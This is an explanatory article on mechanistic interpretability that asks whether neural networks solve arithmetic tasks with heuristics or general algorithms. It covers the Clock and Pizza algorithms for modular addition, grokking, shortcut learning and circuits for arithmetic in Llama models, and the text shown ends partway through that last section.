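# Do neural networks solve tasks with brittle heuristics or general algorithms?

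## What is the difference between a heuristic and a general algorithm in a network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the program's outputs come close to the desired ones. The designers choose the examples and the procedure, but not the method the trained network uses to get its answers, and that method can't be read directly from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it by examining and altering the calculations inside the network. Most recent work in the field concerns the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time.

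Researchers often ask whether a network solves a task with one procedure that works on every input or with shortcuts that happen to work on its training examples. The sum 36 + 59 illustrates the possibilities.

### Three ways to add 36 and 59

Memorisation means storing the answer to each input separately. For example, a lookup table might pair "36 + 59" with 95 in one entry and "36 + 60" with 96 in another, with nothing connecting the two entries.

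A heuristic is a rule that gives useful evidence about the answer for only some inputs of a task. In addition, for example, one heuristic is that if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, the sum ends in 5. Another is that if the first number lies between 34 and 38 and the second between 57 and 61, the sum lies between 91 and 99. Neither rule determines the sum alone, but together they do, because 95 is the only number from 91 to 99 that ends in 5. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules that act independently and whose contributions add up to the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that four language models did arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found rules about size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

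A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer over the whole task, including on inputs unlike those in training. Column addition is a familiar example. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The procedure also relies on memory, since anyone who uses it has to know the hundred sums of two single digits. Unlike a bag of heuristics, it uses the result of one step in the next. The tens column needs the carry from the units column, and the same step repeats for as many columns as the numbers have.

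Suppose a network is trained on 7,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The three methods begin to give different answers as the inputs move away from the training set.

| Method | 36 + 59 (in the training set) | 38 + 57 (same range, not in the training set) | 4,836 + 7,159 (longer than any training sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Right | No entry | No entry |
| Bag of heuristics | Right | Right, if the size rules are narrow enough | Last digit probably right, the rest unreliable |
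| Column addition | Right | Right | Right |

If the size rules are too coarse, the network may miss by exactly ten. For example, a rule that a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties gives something from 80 to 98 allows both 85 and 95. For four-digit numbers, nothing in the training set required the network to learn size rules.

### What right answers leave open

On the 7,000 training sums, all three methods give the same outputs. Testing on the remaining 3,000 would reveal a pure lookup table, but it would not distinguish column addition from a bag of heuristics that covers the range densely. More generally, two models can behave identically on every test input while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For language models, even the check against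 memorisation is weaker, because their training text comes from the web, which often contains the test questions. The survey cites evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in that text can inflate the score.

Whether a network uses a heuristic or a general algorithm starts to matter under distribution shift, when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Longer sums are a shift, and so is a familiar question in unfamiliar wording. A high score on two-digit sums helps predict performance on other two-digit sums, whatever the method. Predicting performance on six-digit sums requires either testing the model on them or knowing something about its method. Testing is usually the easier option when people can say in advance what the new inputs will be. For inputs nobody thought to test, predictions depend mostly on knowledge of the method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators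 of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect this with trust. People rely on someone who has grasped a principle because that understanding carries over to new cases, but a language model's broad success does not reveal whether a principle or "a swarm of shallow heuristics" produced it. Examining the model's internals may not settle the question either, because the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

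A heuristic need not be brittle. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game transcripts, without being given the rules. Beckmann and Queloz recount a test in which researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games. Yet a later analysis of a network of the same design traced its legal moves to many separate heuristics, and Nikankin and colleagues, who cite that analysis, accept that heuristics can do this robustly. Heuristics probably suffice here because Othello, unlike arithmetic, has a bounded set of cases. The board has only 64 squares, and the legality of a move depends only on the lines of discs running out from its square, so a finite set of local rules can cover nearly every case.

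An algorithm does not guarantee right answers either. A pupil who knows column addition can still get a sum wrong by forgetting to carry. In a network, other mechanisms running alongside the algorithm can cause errors. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found a set of parts that processed logical form correctly, but other parts, sensitive to the content of the sentences, could override their output. The model accepted a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one in which apples were a kind of institution. A right or wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of whether a network has a general procedure.

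### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, a mid-sized open model from 2024. It has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it receives "36 + 59 =" as four tokens. This affects the choice of method, because column addition needs separate digits and the model receives 36 as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

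The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The more closely a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies into the current residual stream. The answer to "36 + 59 =" has to appear after the equals sign, so some heads must bring information about 36 and 59 to that position.

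The MLP works within one position. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which fires on some pattern in the residual stream and, when it fires, writes a fixed vector back. If a₁ is the strength with which the first neuron fires and v₁ the vector it writes, the output of the block is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

leaving aside a constant term. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a further formula turns the logits into probabilities. Since the neurons' contributions add, an MLP can easily hold a bag of heuristics. One neuron might fire when the last digits are 6 and 9 and raise the logits of 5, 15, 25 and so on, while another raises everything from 91 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues found a real neuron of this sort in Llama3-8B, which fires on subtractions whose result lies between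 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

### The tools for looking inside

Much of the research aims to find a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task, and then to work out what the circuit does.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the values its parts take on a given input. The simplest kind multiplies an activation vector x by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and treats a positive result as a sign that the information is present. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes with a thousand possible answers, one probe for each layer and position of Llama3-8B. The probes could read the result of a sum accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, which showed where in the network the answer forms. A probe cannot show that later layers use the information it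 reads. It may also have learned something related to its target instead of the target itself. For example, a probe for "politician" can detect people in general unless its training examples include people who are not politicians.

Activation patching goes further by changing the calculation. The researcher replaces one part's activation with its value from another input and observes the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the saved activations in place of its own. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched part carries information about the landmark. This test doesn't detect the parts that handle English grammar, because the grammar is the same in both prompts.

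Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary, and putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can overlook parts that matter, because restoring one part has no effect when the output needs two, and corrupting one part has no effect when another can produce the output without it. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Patching a single direction within an activation can change the output even when the network does not normally use that direction for the task, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

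Ablation removes a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what depends on it. The average is usually the safer choice, since zero can push the network into a state it never normally enters, a problem that *reward-lens* (2026), the description of a software library for such experiments, also flags. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it keeps. Nikankin and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and computed

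faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

where "nothing" is the score with every part ablated. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96 on average over the four operations, on sums that the model gets right. A figure like that shows that the circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour. It does not show which method the circuit uses, since a stored table could score just as high. Ablating single parts can mislead in another way, because some networks have backup heads that take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made good about 70% of the loss, so that an important part looked much less important than it was.

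The logit lens reads a prediction from a middle layer by applying the unembedding directly to the residual stream there, skipping the remaining layers. Beckmann and Queloz report that repeating this at every layer tends to show a prediction forming gradually. Researchers can also apply the lens to the vector that a single neuron writes, to see which tokens it promotes. The lens only detects information that already has the form of a next-token prediction. In Llama3-8B, neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often write information for later layers to process, and the lens reveals little in those cases.

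Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that represent a recognisable concept. A transcoder replaces an MLP and is trained to give the same output from the same input while using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it reconstructs activations instead of imitating the step that produces them (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). After replacing the MLPs with transcoders, a researcher can draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and the weight of each arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes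 tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

However, the graph describes the substitute, which is imperfect. In an 18-layer research model, the best set of transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, after the easiest cases had been removed. To study one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match then holds only for that prompt. The error terms appear in the graph as unexplained nodes. The method also holds attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows "Sally" being copied forward but not why the model attended to that word.

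A substitute could match the original model's outputs perfectly and still work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by suppressing features in the original and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate many layers later. Transcoders may not remain the standard tool for long. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that breaks down the weights themselves and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than conventionally trained transcoders, although part of that lead may come from a difference in the training objective.

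## When does training produce a general algorithm?

The clearest known case of a network learning a general algorithm is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The result of a + b mod P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to do this for P = 113, then worked out its method almost completely. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. By the end of training, it also got nearly all of the other pairs right, so it had not just memorized the answers.

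### The Clock algorithm

The network places every number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 14, they go round 14 times, so neighbouring numbers end up farther apart. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

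To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Writing w for 2πk/P, the usual formulas for the sum of two angles are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The attention heads and the MLP compute the products on the right. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. The network then compares the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

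cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the final weights can hold. The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results, so the logit of c is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

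Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm.

For example, 55 + 71 is 126, or 13 mod 113. With k = 1, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, which is 41.4° past a full turn and matches the angle for 13. But 14 is only 3.2° further on and scores 0.998, so this frequency hardly separates 13 from 14. A different frequency can separate them better but confuse 13 with another number. With k = 14, the score of 14 drops to 0.71, but 21 now scores 0.998, because 21 is 8 more than 13 and 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full 113.

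Several frequencies together solve this, since their near misses fall in different places. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The scores for 55 + 71, if all five count equally, are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
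| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong candidate scores higher than 29 does, so the right answer leads by 2.41 out of a possible 5.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with P. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

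m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For P = 113, the bound requires 12 frequencies for a 50% chance of a lead of half the maximum, and doubling P adds fewer than two. The bound is conservative, since five well-chosen frequencies come close to the same lead. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of P.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked this way. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. When they kept only the parts of the logits belonging to the five frequencies, the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method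 with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

The algorithm is general only over the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The network has memorised an angle for each of the 113 numbers, and those angles work only on a circle that closes at 113, so the network could not add modulo 127 without new training.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a value computed from a by one computed from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies a weight that depends on the tokens by a value taken from one of them. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability by training networks with P = 59 in which every attention weight was fixed at the same constant. They found that these networks used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

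It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor on the right is a direction that depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint in the opposite slice, so the network has to ignore the sign. It can do so with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two MLP neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score of candidate c comes out as roughly

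|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. The factor is zero when they are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. A single Pizza circle is therefore only a heuristic that works for some pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% for three circles and 100% for the complete network. Adding circles helps because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

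Zhong and colleagues then varied how far attention could depart from a constant pattern. As attention gained influence, the algorithm that networks learned changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention influence before this change occurred. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy used circles, while others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves. One task can have several general solutions, and details of the network's design affect which one training finds.

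Researchers disagree about how different the two solutions are. McCracken and colleagues see the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further by re-examining networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each type. In both, the signals reaching the MLP neurons formed the filled disc of a Pizza, and the paper concluded that the Clock in Zhong's sense "does not occur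 naturally in practice". The disagreement is mainly about where and how the network combines the two inputs. Both sides agree that the network represents numbers on circles and uses several frequencies.

This work also blurs the line between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. In the sum 36 + 59, a rule about size and a rule about the last digit overlap at 95, much as the frequencies overlap at 13. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in a two-layer network, where each neuron gives a noisy signal at a single frequency and the errors cancel in what amounts to a majority vote. But the Clock's partial rules all come from one formula that holds for every pair of inputs, whereas a bag of heuristics needs new rules for each new range of numbers. Pretrained language models seem to use versions of both when they add.

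### Grokking

Before the network learned the Clock algorithm, it got the training sums right but failed on the rest. It reached this point within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set, and stayed there for thousands more. Then its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

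The change inside the network was gradual, and the Clock circuit formed well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked this with two measures. The loss when they kept only the five frequencies used by the finished network shows how good the Clock is at each point. The loss on the training sums when they removed those frequencies shows how well the network does without the Clock. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network did as well without the Clock, so it was relying on memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it depended increasingly on the Clock, even for sums it had already memorised, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. It started to get unseen sums right only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost the memorised answers.

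It may seem odd that training changes a network that already gets every training example right. The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. The training procedure then minimises

error on the training examples + α × ½(sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the error is close to zero, the main way to reduce the total is to get the same outputs from smaller weights.

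In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of why a network can start to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something for each new example. A general circuit stays equally efficient, because the new examples already follow its rule. Above some critical training set size, the general circuit is more efficient, and weight decay shifts the network towards it. The shift is delayed because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. In a small simulation, they removed these conditions one at a time. The network never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient, and there was no delay when it learned both circuits equally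 quickly.

Varma and colleagues also tested the theory on transformers doing addition mod 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that those networks could only memorise. To produce the same logits, these networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that used the trigonometric method did not. The theory also implied that a network could lose its general algorithm, which nobody had reported. To test this, they trained a network on all the sums until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset. The general circuit still gave the right answer to every sum in the subset, but memorising so few answers took smaller weights. When the subset was below a threshold size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch improved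 late and only partially on sums outside their training set, in one case to 83% accuracy.

These predictions are impressive, but the theory depends on a feature of modular addition. Varma and colleagues point out that the task seems to allow only two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. On most other tasks, heuristics arguably fall between the two, being more efficient than a lookup table and easier to learn than a full procedure. The theory does not predict when a general algorithm would replace a good set of heuristics.

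### What later work on grokking changed

Researchers still accept the basic account in which a general circuit grows slowly behind a memorising one, and Barez and colleagues present it in their survey of November 2026. They add that the size of the initial weights can cause or prevent grokking, and that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. For example, small transformers can learn to combine two stored facts through grokking.

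The role of weight decay looks less certain. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that some networks grok without it, and suggested that ordinary training might itself slightly favour efficient circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) offers another explanation for the delay before networks generalise. It analyses a very simple model that sorts examples into two classes. One input always indicates the class but is very weak, and several hundred others are pure noise. The model quickly fits its training examples using chance patterns in the noise. It generalises only after it learns the weak signal, which takes much longer, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the signal's strength. Grokking in this model needs no weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent generalisation entirely. The model is far simpler than a transformer, but it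 shows that learning the useful signal slowly can be enough to cause grokking.

A network may also lose a general solution after learning it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a 2026 paper, reports networks that grokked without weight decay and then lost their ability to generalise after about ten million steps on the same data. Varma's theory does not cover this, because it explains such a loss only when there is weight decay and the training set is made smaller.

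There is good evidence that the amount of training data matters. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. The fitted formula accounted for 73% of the variation, so other factors also mattered. Network size may matter more for other abilities, and the ability to plan ahead in writing does seem to increase with size.

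Chance also affects which frequencies a network learns. He et al. found that frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the one that starts out strongest and with the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. This explains why networks trained on identical data end up with different frequencies.

### Too few layers for too many steps

Modular addition takes only a few steps, but many procedures, such as column addition with carries, take more steps for longer inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. If the input is long enough, it cannot follow such a procedure step by step in a single pass.

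In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied this limit in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and each press switches between them. To tell whether the light is on after 1,000 presses, you could follow them one by one, or count them and check whether the count is even. Counting needs far fewer sequential steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can replace the step-by-step method for every automaton, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a large class of automata, a constant number of layers is enough.

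Shortcuts in this sense differ from heuristics because they can be exactly right for every input up to the length they were built for. But the shortcuts that networks learned were often brittle. For example, a network that counts the presses and has learned separately for each count whether it is even will fail on counts that never came up in training. Liu and colleagues found that their trained transformers lost accuracy on longer sequences or when the mix of symbols changed.

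In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas looked for such shortcuts in language models. They trained models to work out the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements, and found that the models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight rearrangements take three rounds this way instead of eight steps, and doubling their number adds one round. The second mechanism starts with a heuristic. Each ordering of the objects can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number, so tracking whether the number is even or odd rules out half of the possible answers. With five objects, that leaves 60 of the 120 orderings, and the model finds the right one among them by combining in pairs as before.

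The models that used only pairwise combination tended to learn faster and generalise better. Li and colleagues could also steer a model towards either mechanism by first training it on a related task that encouraged or discouraged using parity (odd or even). So an easy partial rule can do some harm when the model also learns a general method, and the choice of early training tasks can prevent that harm.

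### Multiplication and its missing steps

Training sometimes fails to produce a general algorithm even when the network is large enough to implement one. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer without intermediate steps. With ordinary training, even a 12-layer model got less than 1% of the products completely right.

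The middle digits of the product are the hardest to learn. If the digits of the two numbers, from the right, are a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, the last digit of the product depends only on a₀b₀. The fourth digit from the right depends on a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀, plus a carry that depends on all the earlier columns. A network that has learned the easy digits gets little guidance towards the hard ones, because none of these pairwise products predicts the digit well on its own. Bai and colleagues found that ordinary training settled into a state that lacked the long-range connections between digits that the task needs.

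A transformer with only two layers learned the task perfectly when it was trained differently. Researchers first trained it on examples with the working written out, then gradually removed the written steps until it had to answer directly. They found that its attention heads computed products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions and retrieved them to compute later digits. The model also represented digits with periodic functions, as the Clock algorithm does.

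Bai and colleagues used this finding to fix the ordinary training. They added a second goal, predicting the running sum of the products at each digit, and a two-layer network then reached about 99% accuracy without seeing written-out steps. Two layers are therefore enough to hold a working method, and the earlier failure came from the training. That failure concerns small networks that must answer immediately, so it doesn't show how well the language models of late 2026 multiply when they can write out steps or run code.

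### The effects of tokeniser and optimiser

How a tokeniser splits numbers also affects what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained randomly initialised transformers with 300 million weights to add. Their tokeniser gave each number from 0 to 999 a single token and split longer numbers into blocks of three digits. They compared two tasks and two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns the error on each batch of examples into changes to the weights.

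In the first task, the numbers had up to nine digits. Each token of the answer is therefore the sum of two blocks, plus any carry, mod 1,000, so the network has to do modular addition. With both optimisers, it learned representations of numbers from which a probe could recover the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

In the second task, each number and each sum fitted into one token. The results were much less dependable than in the first task, which forced the network to break the problem up, even though the second looks easier. The network saw about 500,000 different sums roughly a thousand times each, and nothing in them required it to learn about remainders. Probes for remainders did no better than chance. With AdamW, one random start led to grokking and the other never generalised. Fu and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by pointing out that the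 one-token sums never wrap round, so they would look the same whether the arithmetic was mod 1,000 or mod 1,111.

The base the numbers are written in matters in a similar way. In base 10, the networks learned remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, they learned remainders mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, probes found no such structure. A sum mod 15 splits into separate problems mod 3 and mod 5, but a sum mod 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

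Fu and colleagues also trained models on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text. They then tested how well a probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85 when trained with the Muon optimizer and 72 with AdamW, but Mamba-2, a different design, did slightly better with AdamW. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text, the Muon-trained transformer's score fell to 29. Much of what a model learns about numbers from text therefore comes from the words around them. This knowledge built up gradually during training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

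Periodic representations alone are weak evidence that a network adds by rotating angles, as in the Clock algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, developed an even stronger periodic pattern in its number vectors than the transformer did, but probes for remainders scored no better than chance. Even simple counts of how often each number appears in the text show the same periodic pattern. Fu and colleagues list Nanda's work among the studies that relied on such patterns, which is a little unfair, since Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies and measured the effect on the answers.

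### Do separately trained networks share a core?

If chance and design have so much influence, findings about one network might not apply to another. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that separately trained networks nevertheless share what he calls an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a network's activations that is sufficient and necessary for the task. He finds this core by looking for directions that vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. He then checks that the network still performs well with only those directions and falls to around chance without them.

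He first trained three small transformers, from different random starts, to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each, a core of 3 directions out of 64 was enough for full performance. The three cores lay nearly at right angles, but after a suitable change of coordinates they matched with correlations around 0.99. Each core also reproduced the characteristic numbers that describe how the process behaves over time.

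Schiffman then did the same with three two-layer transformers that added mod 53. When each network grokked, a core that worked by rotation appeared in it. He found the rotation without assuming it, by fitting the best linear rule for how the core changes when one of the inputs goes up by 1. The three networks used different sets of frequencies. With continued weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, as the network spread the same calculation over nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. This complicates the idea that weight decay favours simple solutions. Spreading a calculation over many frequencies keeps the sum of the squared weights low, so the solution it favours can be highly repetitive.

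The same method found a shared core in six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and reversing that direction switched the choice.

There is better evidence for shared cores than for shared algorithms. Finding a direction that carries "plural" shows where a model keeps the result, but many separate heuristics about words and endings could have produced that result. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, but both end with a score that depends on the angle of a + b, so a method that looks for rotation might well find the same core in both. The small experiments also used only three networks each, all of one design, on tasks whose strong structure may have pushed the networks towards the same solution. In Fu's one-token sums, which lacked such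 structure, one run generalised and another did not, although they differed only in their random initialisation.

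## How do language models add two numbers?

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, unlike the small networks that learn the Clock algorithm, which are trained only on modular sums. Since 2024, researchers have described their method in four ways: as a bag of heuristics, as the rotation of a helix, as parallel estimates of the size and last digit of the answer, and as a separate circuit for each digit. These descriptions overlap. The evidence comes mostly from small and mid-sized models that had to answer immediately, with numbers short enough to fit in one token, so it doesn't show how a leading model of late 2026 works through a long calculation.

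### A bag of heuristics in four models

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The models differed widely in accuracy:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
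| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models' division scores overstate their ability, because the task ignores remainders and half of the valid prompts have the answer 0. The search for a circuit used only prompts that the model got right, so the result for Pythia's subtraction applies only to its rare correct answers.

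To find the circuit, the researchers patched one attention head or MLP at a time, for example by replacing its activation on "226 − 68 =" with its activation on "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if this lowered the probability of 158, the correct answer, or raised that of 38, the answer to the other prompt. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used for all four operations. Each copies the content of one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position.

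By then, the first MLP has already added some information about each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The heads copy this information across, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. Together, these components form the circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the team treated each of the four operations as having its own circuit.

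They then plotted how strongly each important neuron fired for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a recognisable rule. Some neurons fire when a number or the result falls within a range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Some respond to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few fire when the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction means the answer is 0. In division, other neurons promote a small set of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

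A neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the prompts that fit the rule were also among those that activated the neuron most strongly. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Some of them could have matched by luck, because the list of possible rules was long. It included ranges, digit patterns, and 83 remainder rules for each number and for the result.

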